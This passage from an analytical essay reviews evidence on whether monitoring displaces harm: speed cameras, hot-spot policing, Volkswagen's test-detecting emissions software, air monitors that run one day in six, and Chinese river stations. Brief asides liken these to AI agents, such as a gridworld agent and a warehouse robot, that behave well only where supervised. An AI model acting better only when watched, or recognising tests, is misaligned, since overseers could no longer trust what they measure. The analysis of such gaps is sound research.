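Tang then estimated the effect separately for every 100 metres of road, out to 2 kilometres from the camera. The reductions were largest next to the camera and had disappeared by about 700 metres. Beyond 1.5 kilometres, collisions, serious injuries and deaths rose slightly, which he thinks could be caused by a small proportion of drivers who speed up once they are out of range.

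He calls this rebound "suggestive" and quite small beside the reductions near the camera. He plots the estimates with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't state a figure for the rise, so his text doesn't give enough to calculate the displacement quotient, which crime researchers use to compare changes nearby with changes at the target. Before the cameras, there were about 4.1 collisions per kilometre per year on the roads around them. The stretches between 1.5 and 2 kilometres away on both sides total one kilometre, so collisions there would have to rise by 1.13 a year, or about 28%, to cancel the benefit. That would be a larger percentage change than the one at the camera itself, which doesn't fit his description of the rebound as small. The net effect within 2 kilometres is therefore very likely still a reduction.

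The kangaroo effect also explains the rebound poorly. If drivers return to their usual speed within 500 metres, extra crashes should begin soon after the camera, not a kilometre later. With twenty bands of road and four outcomes, a few small rises could appear by chance.

A large rebound also looks unlikely in Norway. *Speed cameras reduce the number of severe accidents by half*, from the Institute of Transport Economics (TØI), reports on fixed cameras installed there between 2000 and 2010. For those installed from 2004 on, injury crashes fell by 32% between 100 metres before the camera and 1 kilometre after it, and by 9% when the stretch extended to 3 kilometres after it. If crashes were spread evenly along the road, a 32% fall on the shorter stretch and no change beyond it would mean an 11% fall over the longer one. That is only slightly more than the observed 9%, though the gap would be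 wider if crashes were concentrated near the camera, as they often are.

### Whether the benefit survives the rebound

Tang also estimates that a camera brings an annual benefit of £439,279 at an annual cost of £418,160, a net gain of £21,119. The benefit counts only the 500 metres on either side of the camera, so on these figures a rebound beyond that range equal to 5% of the benefit would cancel the gain.

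But the cost looks far too high. Most of it is time lost by passing drivers, and Tang assumes that each loses 1.24 minutes, which is how long it takes to drive the whole kilometre around the camera at 48 km/h. At the 58 km/h he assumes they drove before, the same kilometre takes 1.03 minutes, so the delay is about 12 seconds. Correcting this lowers the cost to roughly £129,000, and the rebound would have to undo about 70% of the benefit before the camera stopped being worthwhile.

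### Sites chosen after bad years

A bigger threat to the result is regression to the mean. Authorities pick a camera site after several bad years, and some of those crashes are bad luck, so the number of crashes would tend to fall even without a camera.

Owen, Ursachi and Allsop (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain*, measured this for cameras that check average speed over a stretch of road. In the period authorities used to choose a site, fatal and serious collisions were 24.9% more frequent than in the other years before installation, and all injury collisions were 16.7% more frequent. A return to normal would look like a 20% fall in fatal and serious collisions and a 14% fall in all injury collisions.

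Tang's comparison doesn't clearly remove this effect. Nearly all his sites had bad years just before they got cameras, so the natural fall in collisions coincides with installation. His comparison sites are often having bad years of their own. If collision counts at his sites were inflated as much as those in Owen and colleagues' study, the true fall would be 6% or 7% instead of 20%. The fall is concentrated near the cameras, but this doesn't help separate their effect from luck, because the bad luck would be concentrated there too.

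When Tang added 694 sites that met the crash criteria but never received a camera, the estimated fall in collisions was only 9%. He considers this too low because authorities may have passed over those sites, expecting the crashes to subside. That is plausible, but authorities can't have screened out every site whose crash count was high by chance. The reductions did grow over the years after installation, which supports his larger figure because a simple return to normal wouldn't produce that growth.

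The effect on collisions is probably real but smaller than the headline range, perhaps nearer 9% than 39%. The effect on deaths is harder to explain away because it was still 53% with the extra sites included.

### Hiding the camera

Drivers who can't tell where a camera is can't slow down only near it. As with the gridworld agent that has no cue, the chance of punishment only has to exceed a threshold to deter them. Marciano and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with 58 students, each of whom drove the same 24-kilometre road on three days. One group saw ten cameras on pillars with yellow boxes. The other saw only warning signs at the start, although the simulator checked speed at the same ten places. Speeding at these places led to a fine, while speeding at ten other points earned a small bonus, to imitate the time a real driver saves.

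| Speed limit (km/h) | Hidden cameras, whole stretch | Visible cameras, whole stretch | Within 150 m of a visible camera | Between visible cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.6 | 82.8 | 52.4 | 87.6 |
| 90 | 84.6 | 101.3 | 79.7 | 105.1 |

When the cameras were visible, median speeds were roughly at the limit near them and above it elsewhere. This gap grew with practice, as speeds near the cameras fell in later sessions and speeds between them were highest in the last one.

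Half of each group heard a camera click when it caught them, while the other half got an email about two days after the session. Drivers who had hidden cameras and heard the click stayed close to the limit from the start. Those who had hidden cameras and got the email sped at first but slowed down after the first session, once they had presumably heard about their fines. The click also lowered speeds between visible cameras, but not to the limit.

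The experiment is good evidence that drivers obey the limit near visible cameras, but it doesn't reliably show how fast people drive on real roads. A median of 87.6 km/h where the limit is 50 is hard to believe, and Marciano and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought the limit was 90. Participants also didn't risk a crash or a large fine. Because no group drove without cameras, the speeds between visible cameras may be what these students would have driven anyway. Hidden cameras clearly worked better than visible ones, but the experiment can't show that visible ones made anything worse.

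Field trials support this. According to Tang's literature review, a hidden-camera programme in New Zealand reduced collisions by 11% and casualties by 19%, and its effect spread more widely along the roads than that of visible cameras. In British Columbia, police used photo radar at 12 places along 22 kilometres of highway, and collisions fell by 16% over the whole corridor. The benefit spread to places with no radar (a "diffusion of benefits") because drivers couldn't be sure where it was operating.

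When most of the danger is at one bend or school crossing, a visible camera can be better than a hidden one because its yellow box shows drivers where to slow down. Hidden cameras also make it easier for critics to argue that the real purpose is to collect fines.

### Measuring speed along the whole stretch

An average-speed system extends camera coverage instead of concealing it. RoSPA's *Speed cameras factsheet* describes cameras that read each number plate at the start and end of a stretch of road, which can be from a few hundred metres to many miles long. The system divides the distance by the time taken. Braking at a camera barely lowers a driver's average speed because it slows the car for only a few seconds.

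However, the limit applies to the average speed, like the budget of a constrained Markov decision process, so a driver can still speed on part of the stretch. Suppose the stretch is 10 kilometres long and the limit is 100 km/h, so the trip must take at least 6 minutes. A driver can do the first half at 120 km/h and the second at about 86 km/h, and the system records no violation. If the fatal crash rate rises with the fourth power of speed, as the rule of thumb implies, her risk is about 30% higher than at a steady 100 km/h. She could also drive the whole way at 120 km/h and stop for a minute before the last camera. Few people would do either, since neither saves time over the whole stretch.

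Average-speed cameras seem to reduce serious crashes more than fixed ones do. Owen and colleagues analysed 25 British sites covering 294 kilometres, left out the years with many collisions that led to each site's selection, and compared the trend with the one on similar roads. Fatal and serious collisions fell by 36.4% (95% confidence interval 25% to 46%), and injury collisions of all kinds fell by 16% (9% to 22%). At a few sites where authorities had considered the cameras but not installed them, collisions fell by only 3%, which could be chance.

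*Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* is a meta-analysis of studies on fixed cameras and average-speed systems ("section control"). In the pooled results, fixed cameras reduced crashes by about 20%, an effect that faded with distance from the camera. Section control reduced crashes by 30%, and crashes that killed or severely injured someone by 56%, but the section control figures come from only four studies.

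Owen and colleagues counted collisions inside the enforced stretches, so their results can't rule out a rise just beyond them. Høye (2014), in *Evaluation of the crash effects of section control*, looked at crashes both inside and beyond the enforced stretches at 14 Norwegian sites. Between the cameras, injury crashes fell by 12% to 22%, and the number of people killed or severely injured fell by 49% to 54%. On the 3 kilometres of road after the last camera, in each direction, injury crashes fell by 46%. It is suspicious that injury crashes fell at least twice as much outside the enforced stretch as inside it, and chance or some other change probably explains part of the difference. Even so, the fall beyond the cameras is hard to reconcile with drivers making up time as soon as they leave the enforced stretch.

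### Taking another road

Drivers who dislike a long stretch of road with speed cameras can also leave it, which would move their speeding to roads without cameras that are often narrower. Residents near the A9 in Scotland, which has average-speed cameras, suspected that drivers were doing this. After a complaint to ministers that drivers were using side roads as a "rat-run", engineers tracked vehicles and counted traffic on two alternative routes from 5 to 11 January 2015 (Transport Scotland, *A9 parallel running report*, 2015).

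Transport Scotland found no sign that average speed cameras on the A9 had diverted significant traffic to other roads. Its *Performance data for A9 and the average speed cameras published* reports that speeding on the A9 fell by about 76%, and speeding by 10 mph or more fell by at least 96%. Journeys between Perth and Inverness took longer, which gave drivers a reason to use other routes, but traffic on the A9 was over 2% higher than the year before. The Scottish Government later said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that monitoring of parallel routes showed no problems with traffic volume or speed.

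The agency responsible for the road did the checking itself, and one week in early January could miss diversion in the tourist season. But rising traffic on the A9 makes a large shift to side roads unlikely. Tang made a similar check for fixed cameras by repeating his analysis for motorways and A-roads alone, where drivers have fewer alternatives. If drivers changing roads had caused most of the fall in collisions elsewhere, the fall should have been much smaller on these roads, but it was 19% to 21%, close to the result for all roads.

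## Police patrols at crime hot spots and crime on nearby streets

Offenders can avoid a police patrol by moving to another street, but crime is so concentrated that police still have good reason to focus on a few places. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) report in *Place-based interventions at scale* that 2% of street segments (the stretches between two intersections) in Bogotá, Colombia, had all the murders and a quarter of all other reported crimes from 2012 to 2015. Hot spots policing means putting extra officers in such places, and more than 90% of US police agencies use some form of it.

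Critics of hot spot patrols say that crime simply moves to nearby streets. A patrol raises the chance of arrest on one street but changes it little on the next, so an offender who responds to the risk has a reason to move. But police record crime on both streets, so displacement is easier to look for here than in the warehouse corridor, where the harm was not counted.

### How crime can move

Most studies check only whether crime has moved to nearby streets, but it can move in other ways too:

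- Place: a robber works a few streets away.
- Time: he comes back after the patrol has left.
- Target: he robs shops instead of pedestrians.
- Method: he carries a knife instead of a gun.
- Type of offence: he gives up robbery and sells drugs.

Like the warehouse robot, an offender moves only if he can find a less risky option that he prefers to giving up. Blattman and colleagues reason that if crime doesn't move, profitable places may be few, offenders may dislike moving, or a small rise in risk may put them off crime altogether. The crime may also have had no lasting motive. For example, if a patrol prevents a fight outside a bar, the fight is unlikely to start two streets away.

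Extra patrols can also reduce crime on nearby streets, an effect called diffusion of benefits. This happens partly because offenders don't know exactly where the patrolled area ends, much as drivers in British Columbia didn't know where the photo radar was.

### The weighted displacement quotient

To compare what happened nearby with what happened at the hot spot, researchers often use the weighted displacement quotient. It needs crime counts before and after the programme from the target area (A), a buffer zone around it (B) and a control area (C) that the programme shouldn't affect:

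WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. Suppose crime falls from 200 to 150 in the target area, rises from 100 to 110 in the buffer, and stays at 1,000 in the control area. The numerator is 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the quotient is −0.2. The buffer gained one crime for every five the target area lost, for a net reduction of 40 crimes.

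When crime in the target area has fallen relative to the control area, a positive quotient means diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the benefit, and one below −1 means displacement exceeded the benefit. If crime in the target area has risen instead, the signs reverse and the quotient is misleading.

The result depends heavily on the control area, as these three cases show:

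| What happened in the control area | Target | Buffer | Control | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 → 150 | 100 → 110 | 1,000 → 1,000 | −0.20 |
| Crime was falling everywhere | 200 → 150 | 100 → 110 | 1,000 → 900 | −0.67 |
| Displaced crime reached it | 200 → 150 | 100 → 110 | 1,000 → 1,040 | −0.10 |

In the second case, the target would have fallen to 180 and the buffer to 90 without any programme, so the police prevented 30 crimes and displaced 20. In the third case, the programme prevented no crimes. All 50 moved, 10 to the buffer and 40 to the control area, and the total is still 1,300. Yet going by the quotient, 90% of the benefit survived.

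Small counts are also a problem. If crimes occur independently, a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the rise in the buffer here could easily be noise.

### The Campbell review

The largest summary of the evidence is *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It covers 65 studies with 78 separate tests of hot spots policing. Fifty-one of the studies came from the United States, and 27 assigned the extra policing at random.

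In 62 of the 78 tests, the researchers reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder. The pooled effect was small but statistically significant, and smaller still in the randomized studies. "Small" refers to a scale in which the review converts a ratio of crime counts into standard deviations:

d = (√3/π) · ln(ratio)

The fall from 200 to 150 in the example, with no change in the control area, gives a ratio of 0.75 and an effect of about −0.16. So a programme that cuts crime by a quarter can still have a small effect on this scale.

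Only 46 of the 78 tests included a check for displacement or diffusion. Braga and colleagues conclude that diffusion is the more likely of the two, but the studies disagree with each other:

| Programme | Area checked | Crime nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland, drug problems | 500 feet | fell |
| New York, Operation Impact | adjacent blocks | fell |
| Lowell, Massachusetts | two blocks | no clear change |
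| Boston, Safe Street Teams | two blocks | no clear change |
| Philadelphia, foot patrols | zones drawn by the researchers | rose, by less than the fall at the hot spots |
| Jacksonville, work on underlying problems | 500 feet | rose |
| Sacramento, extra patrols | two blocks | rose |

The result can also differ by type of crime within one programme. In Camden, New Jersey, researchers using the displacement quotient found that violent crime, burglary and drug crime fell in the area around the target area, while vehicle crime moved there from the target area.

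The search for studies ended in February 2017. In a more recent study, *The effects of community-infused problem-oriented policing in crime hot spots*, Taylor, Liu and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 102 hot spots in two cities to standard patrol or to a programme in which police worked on local problems with residents. They found no main effect.

### Two markets in Jersey City

In a 2006 study in Jersey City, New Jersey, David Weisburd and colleagues mainly examined whether police intervention displaces crime to nearby areas. The study, now reprinted as *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2026), followed two sites where police had intervened, one with street prostitution and one with a drug market. According to Braga and colleagues, crime fell by 45% at the first and 58% at the second. Weisburd's team found that crime had also fallen in the areas one and two blocks away.

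The study used social and field observations at the sites as well as police data, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Weisburd*. The observations matter for these offences because neither a drug buyer nor a seller is likely to call the police. The fieldwork and interviews with people who had been arrested also indicated that offenders hadn't moved into the surrounding streets.

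This is good evidence that these two markets didn't move to nearby streets. It is weaker evidence about moves of more than two blocks, and the interviews would have missed any offender who avoided arrest by leaving. Two sites are also few to support the study's conclusion that diffusion is "the most likely outcome" of such policing. However, *Policing Drug Hot Spots* (2026 reprint), an earlier randomized experiment on drug markets in the same city, supports that conclusion. It found little displacement, and two separate methods gave evidence of diffusion.

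### The Bogotá experiment

In 2016 Bogotá's new mayor wanted more police and better services on high-crime streets, and the city let researchers choose the streets at random. Blattman and colleagues started with 1,919 street segments. For eight months, 756 got extra patrols, 201 got municipal services such as street cleaning and lighting repairs, and 75 were in both groups. The other 1,037 got neither.

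Streets without the extra patrols had about 92 minutes of police time a day, and the treated streets had 77 minutes more. The city hired no new officers, but each patrol area has about 130 street segments and at most two got extra time, so the others lost only about a minute each. Police did their usual work on the treated streets and made no more arrests there than elsewhere. Any effect on crime therefore came from deterring offenders rather than locking them up, so they were still free to go somewhere else.

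The 2019 manuscript gives these estimates for crimes reported to the police:

| Place or type of crime | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treated streets, all crime | −101 | not given |
| Streets within 250 m, all crime | +914 | not given |
| Whole city, all crime | +813 | −914 to 1,926 |
| Whole city, property crime | +990 | −316 to 1,941 |
| Whole city, violent crime | −177 | −894 to 347 |
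| Whole city, homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −176 to 56 |

Extra patrols cut reported crime by about 13% on the treated streets, and municipal services cut it by about 18%, but both effects could be due to chance. On nearby streets, extra patrols were associated with a rise of 0.017 crimes per street over the eight months. There were 52,095 such streets, so this rise adds up to nearly nine times the reduction on the treated streets. If there were no real effect, a result at least this extreme would occur about 11% of the time.

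The evidence that crime moved is therefore weak, and even the direction of the estimated effect depends on the model. When the researchers counted how many patrolled streets lay near each street, instead of noting only whether there was one, the estimate changed from an increase in nearby crime to a slight decrease. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary written for police, omits this uncertainty when it says that a rise in nearby crime more than offset any crime deterred.

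The evidence for a difference between types of crime is somewhat stronger. Property crime rose relative to violent crime, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The estimated drop of 60 homicides and sexual assaults is about 5% of the city's total. The interval around this estimate includes no change and a small rise, so the evidence for a drop is suggestive at best, but these are the crimes a city would most want to prevent.

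Reported crime fell much more on the 75 streets that got both treatments, by 57% in the 2019 manuscript and by 45.6% in the published article, according to CEBCP. These streets happened to have more crime to begin with, and the result is not statistically significant unless the analysis adjusts for that, so Blattman and colleagues treat it with caution.

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports that the confidence intervals rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2%, where the 2019 manuscript said 2% to 3%. This limit mainly concerns whether benefits spread to other streets. Streets in the control group averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months, so the 882 treated streets would have had about 655 without treatment. If 813 crimes are 2% of the city's total, then that total is about 40,000, and preventing every crime on the treated streets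 would have cut it by only 1.6%. A larger fall could only have come from benefits that spread to other streets. The experiment shows that these benefits weren't large, which matters because much of the case for hot spots policing depends on them.

### Why the two bodies of evidence disagree

The Campbell review includes an early version of the Bogotá experiment, so the two sets of results aren't wholly separate. They still point to different conclusions, for several possible reasons.

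Santiago Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, explains the role of statistical power in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Suppose a city has 100 hot spots with 10 crimes each, and police remove all the crime from half of them. The drop of 10 crimes per treated hot spot is easy to detect. But if those 10 crimes spread evenly over 20 neighbouring streets, each street gains only half a crime. A study could easily fail to distinguish that increase from zero, and a reader might wrongly conclude that no crime had moved.

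The typical study has fewer than 30 treated hot spots. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, the working paper that preceded the article, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) argue that a study of this size can't reliably detect even spillovers as large as 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations. Their Bogotá study could detect spillovers of 0.02 standard deviations. They also doubt the precision of earlier results, because eight of the 13 estimates of nearby effects in a previous edition of the Campbell review had p-values below 0.001. None of the Bogotá estimates did, even with hundreds of treated streets.

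The criticism of precision is fair, but it doesn't explain why small studies find diffusion more often than displacement, since chance alone should produce errors in both directions. By Blattman and colleagues' own count, six of the nine better studies with more than 15 control units found diffusion and three found displacement, though with so few studies that split could still be due to chance.

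Studies can also overstate the effect of patrols when crime moves to the streets used for comparison. Suppose a patrolled hot spot and its unpatrolled comparison have 50 crimes each, and 10 move from the first to the second. The counts become 40 and 60, a difference of 20, which is twice the fall at the patrolled hot spot, though the total hasn't changed. In Bogotá, 705 of the 1,163 untreated segments lay within 250 metres of a patrolled one, so the researchers compared treated segments with untreated ones farther away. Diffusion, in which patrols also reduce crime on nearby streets, causes the opposite error if those streets are used for comparison.

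Comparing streets near treated ones with streets farther away can create a false impression of displacement, because streets in a crowded city centre are almost always close to a treated street and also tend to have more crime. Blattman and colleagues therefore weighted each street by how likely it was to end up near a treated one. Without these weights and their method of testing significance, they would have found much larger displacement, with high apparent certainty.

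The Bogotá researchers counted crime farther from the hot spots than most earlier researchers, who usually stopped at one or two blocks (100 to 150 metres). Some of those earlier researchers looked for spillovers only after the extra policing had ended, whereas the Bogotá estimates cover the months when patrols were active. Crime may fall on the next block, where a patrol is still visible, and rise two or three blocks farther on. Bogotá's main estimate wouldn't show such a pattern because it averages everything within 250 metres.

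*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) reviews 43 studies, none of them randomized, of programmes in medium-sized and large areas. It pools the results of 20 and finds no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall. This suggests that large-scale displacement is uncommon, though a pooled average can hide opposite effects in different programmes.

### Calculated crimes and crimes of passion

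Blattman and colleagues suggest that motive explains the difference between property and violent crime. A thief deterred on one street still wants money and may steal on the next, but a fight that is prevented usually doesn't happen later. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of Bogotá's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights. Two studies cited in the 2019 manuscript also fit this explanation. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and in an experiment in India, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints.

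But people who sell drugs or sex also have a lasting motive, and in Jersey City they didn't move. This may be because such markets are tied to their locations. Braga and colleagues describe a typical one as a badly lit corner near a main road, with an abandoned building for hiding drugs and a steady flow of customers. A seller can easily walk two blocks, but he would leave the customers and hiding places behind. Tobón similarly expects crime in general to stay put if the profits are concentrated in a few fixed places.

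A trial in Medellín, Colombia, is harder to fit to either explanation. In *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, researchers assigned 384 of 967 hot spots to six months of extra patrols. According to slides from the National Academies, car thefts fell by about 56% on the patrolled streets and about 11% citywide, and they also fell at nearby hot spots. Other crimes didn't change. Car thieves usually want money, and cars are parked all over a city, so car theft seems like a crime that should have moved to other streets. Blattman and colleagues, citing an earlier draft of the trial, say its citywide estimates are too uncertain to rule out displacement.

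Offenders' motives probably matter, but they don't predict the result of a particular programme. A police chief in a city with a few entrenched drug corners has fairly good reason to expect little displacement over short distances. For ordinary theft across a large city, it is uncertain even whether patrols will raise or lower crime on nearby streets.

### What these studies can't detect

Every study described here would miss crime that moved far enough. Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that some offenders surely go to distant streets where crime pays well and the risk is low, and that their design can't measure this. If those streets are in the comparison group, the study also overstates the benefit of patrols, as in the third case of the quotient. A trial that randomized whole cities would detect more of this displaced crime, but it would need many cities.

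Fewer studies look for displacement in time. During Operation Impact, a programme to reduce violence in Newark, New Jersey, overall violence also fell in the hours when the extra officers were off duty, but robbery moved into those hours. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Military Policing Program in Colombia* reports that, in a trial of military patrols, there was a large rise in crime in the weeks after the soldiers left. Offenders waiting for the soldiers to leave can't explain the rise, because the patrols hadn't reduced crime while they lasted.

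Changes of target, method or offence are harder to detect because they can change how much crime police record. In Bogotá, only about 27% of victims said they had reported the crime. Victims report vehicle theft most often, because insurers require it. In a hypothetical example, patrols lead thieves to steal 50 phones instead of 50 cars. Victims would have reported 40 of the car thefts but report only 10 of the phone thefts, so police records show 30 fewer crimes although the number of thefts is the same.

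Blattman and colleagues also tested whether more police on a street might lead more victims to report crimes. In their survey, people on treated streets were no more likely to say they would report a future crime. That supports the comparison between streets, but it doesn't test whether offenders switched to crimes that people rarely report.

Finally, a count of crimes gives minor and serious offences the same weight. In a randomized trial by the West Midlands police in England, calls about street crime and antisocial behaviour fell by 14% at the treated hot spots relative to the others, and also fell nearby, a diffusion of benefits. But an index that weights each crime by its severity rose in the treated areas, so the programme may have increased the harm there.

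## Pollution limits enforced by intermittent tests and monitors

Pollution regulators can use instruments, but an instrument measures only during a test, on certain days or at one point on a river. Polluters often know when and where it measures, and so do the local officials who are held responsible for the readings.

### Diesel cars that could recognize a test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In the emissions test for the certificate, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. The test therefore measures the car's exhaust only on the rollers, not on the road, where people breathe it.

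Thompson, Carder and colleagues measured the on-road emissions of three diesel cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, commissioned the work from West Virginia University. The team fitted each car with a portable instrument and drove it over five routes in California, including a highway, city streets and a mountain road. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers. The important results were for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog. Thiruvengadam, a member of the team, identified the cars in slides (2019).

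| Car | NOx on the rollers | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | about 0.5 times the standard | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | about 0.4 times | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | not part of the laboratory tests | at or below the standard, but about 10 times on the mountain road |

The road tests should have been easier to pass because the cars started warm, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start, when more NOx usually escapes. On an additional trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometre, six times the standard and 16 times its laboratory result. But it met the standard on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

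None of this proved that anyone had cheated. The BMW's result on the mountain road may only mean that the laboratory cycle includes no comparable driving. For the Jetta, Thompson and colleagues pointed to one technical cause, a rise in NOx of 19% to 90% while the car's particle filter was cleaning itself, but that increase is far too small to explain emissions of 15 to 35 times the standard.

On 18 September 2015, EPA sent Volkswagen a notice of violation. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected when they were being tested for emissions and turned on the full controls only then. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. ICCT's *Real-World Versus Type-Approval NOx and CO2 Emissions from Diesel Cars in Europe* (2017) reports that 590,000 cars in the United States were affected.

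Volkswagen reduced pollution only where the regulator measured it. The limit didn't move pollution onto the road, since without a limit these cars would presumably have polluted at least as much there. But the false test results let Volkswagen sell cars whose road emissions were too high to qualify for a certificate. Accurate tests would have kept those cars off the market or forced Volkswagen to run the controls all the time.

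A week after the notice, EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for such software (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). Software can recognize only a test that follows a known pattern, so an unfamiliar test works much like the random inspections that Leike and colleagues suggested for the absent-supervisor grid. European regulators were already preparing a bigger change. ICCT (2014) describes a European Commission working group on rules that would make real driving part of the approval of new cars. After the Volkswagen case, several European governments and independent organizations also tested emissions from recent diesel models.

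Road tests can also miss pollution, because the result depends on the route. The Passat would have passed on a flat highway with the cruise control on and failed badly in the hills. A manufacturer that knows the route can prepare the car for it.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

In the United States, a public calendar shows in advance when particle pollution will be measured. The EPA decides for each county whether its air meets national limits on particles such as soot and dust. A county that fails faces stricter plans for its factories and, if the failure lasts, can lose federal approval for highway projects.

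Most particle monitors draw air through a filter, which someone must collect and send to a laboratory. In 1993, EPA estimated that this cost about $41,000 a year per site for daily measurements and $21,000 for one measurement every six days. EPA therefore lets many sites measure one day in six. These sites all follow the same cycle, and EPA publishes the dates before the year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the air on monitored and unmonitored days. The monitors themselves can't show the difference, so he used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning. It measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres. His main sample covers 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. In its simplest form, the estimate is β in

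log(particles) = constant + β · D + error

where D is 1 on an unmonitored day and 0 on a monitored one. Hardly anything else that affects the air follows a six-day cycle, so β should capture the effect of the schedule alone.

Particle levels were 1.6% higher on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle than on the monitored day, and they didn't differ significantly among those five days. Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured toxic pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but weren't used to enforce a legal limit. After 490 of the particle sites closed, the gap around them, which had been about 2.1%, disappeared.

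A gap of 1.6% doesn't change whether most counties comply. During the study, the three-year average for fine particles had to stay below 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If the gap in the satellite data also holds for ground readings, a county with a recorded average of 14.9 had a true average of about 15.1. But the gap exceeded 7% after months in which fine particles had been above 15, while Zou detected no gap when pollution was far below the limit. With a 7% gap, the true average is nearly 6% above the recorded one.

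Cleaner air on monitored days could mean that polluters emitted less or that they moved the same emissions to other days. To distinguish between these, Zou looked at what happened after monitoring sites closed. Pollution rose on the days when the monitor used to run and changed little on the others, so he concludes that polluters had cut back on monitored days without shifting those emissions to other days.

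This test is weaker than it looks. If polluters had spread the missing emissions evenly over the other five days, each would have been only about 0.35% dirtier. The satellite data are too noisy to show that, since even an estimated 0.87% rise in average pollution after a closure wasn't statistically significant. Tobón described the same difficulty with crime that spreads thinly over many streets. The flat pattern across the cycle is better evidence that the emissions didn't move to other days. A factory that postponed work because of the monitor would probably catch up the next day, and the next day was no dirtier than the rest. So this is most likely another case of pollution that fell only when someone was measuring it.

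### Who responds to the calendar

EPA's penalties apply to whole counties, so a single factory gains little by cutting emissions when the monitor is running if its neighbours don't. The size of the gap varies with the previous month's readings, which local air agencies see but factories usually don't.

Zou therefore examined Action Days, on which local governments warn of bad air and ask people to drive less and save energy. Agencies base these warnings on forecasts but have some discretion. Among 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. Earlier research found that such warnings cut traffic in the San Francisco area by 3% to 3.5%. In six-day cycles that included a warning, the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was 5% to 7%.

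This is good evidence that some agencies time their warnings to the monitors. The timing can't explain the whole gap, because Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 warnings in ten years. Warnings are meant to protect people with asthma as well as to clean the air, and these people were slightly less likely to get one on a day when no monitor was running.

Industry probably contributes to the gaps as well. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which use only about 60% of their capacity and so can choose when to produce. Coal power plants, by contrast, often run around the clock, and adjusting their output for one day in six would be expensive. Counties with high pollution and a record of violations were also more likely to have large gaps.

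### Water stations that record only what flows past them

A river monitoring station can run every day and still miss most of the pollution around it, because it records what factories upstream release but not what factories downstream release.

China's environment ministry set up its national river stations in the 1990s mainly for scientific purposes, and chose their locations by features such as the depth and speed of the water. In 2003 the central government set water quality targets for the stations, and the readings began to count toward the promotion of local officials, who could threaten polluting factories with suspension or temporary closure. An official with one factory just upstream of a station and another just downstream had a reason to clean up only the upstream one.

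*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compares firms on the two sides of 161 stations from 2000 to 2007. Its regression discontinuity design fits a line on each side relating firms' outcomes to their distance from the station, then measures the gap between the two lines at the station. Neighbouring firms should be alike except for how strictly officials treat them, and before 2003 they were.

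| Outcome | Firms just upstream, compared with firms just downstream |
|---|---|
| Chemical oxygen demand (organic pollution in the water) | 52% to 57% lower |
| Productivity, polluting industries | at least 24% lower |
| Productivity, other industries | no significant difference |
| Productivity in 2000–2002, polluting industries | no significant difference |
| Operating time | about 200 hours a year shorter |

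Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell because the upstream firms bought treatment equipment that cleans water but makes nothing to sell. The loss was confined to firms within about 5 kilometres of the station, since pollution from farther upstream mostly disperses before it arrives.

Other results suggest that the officials' careers are the cause. Upstream firms paid higher discharge fees than downstream firms although they released less. The productivity gap was large where the local party secretary was young enough to be promoted, and small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was past the usual age limit.

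As with patrolled and unpatrolled streets, we can't tell from the gap between the two sides what happened to the total. If two factories each released 100 tonnes before 2003, and the upstream one later released 57% less than the downstream one, they could be releasing 43 and 100 tonnes, which is a real cut, or 60 and 140, which is the same total with some of it moved downstream.

To check whether upstream regulation had affected the downstream firms, He and colleagues replaced those firms with similar ones that were not near any monitoring station. They found no significant sign of an effect. The check uses productivity, not emissions, so it is only indirect evidence about pollution. They had also excluded firms that belonged to a larger company, nearly 5% of the survey, because a parent company might shift production between its plants. This makes the estimate of the cost of regulation cleaner,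 but it leaves out the firms that could move pollution most easily.

Until 2007 polluting firms didn't cluster downstream of the stations, probably because large factories are slow and expensive to move. He and colleagues do find this clustering in later data. So at first officials mostly reduced pollution where the stations could record it and left the rest uncounted, and pollution shifted downstream later as firms chose where to locate.

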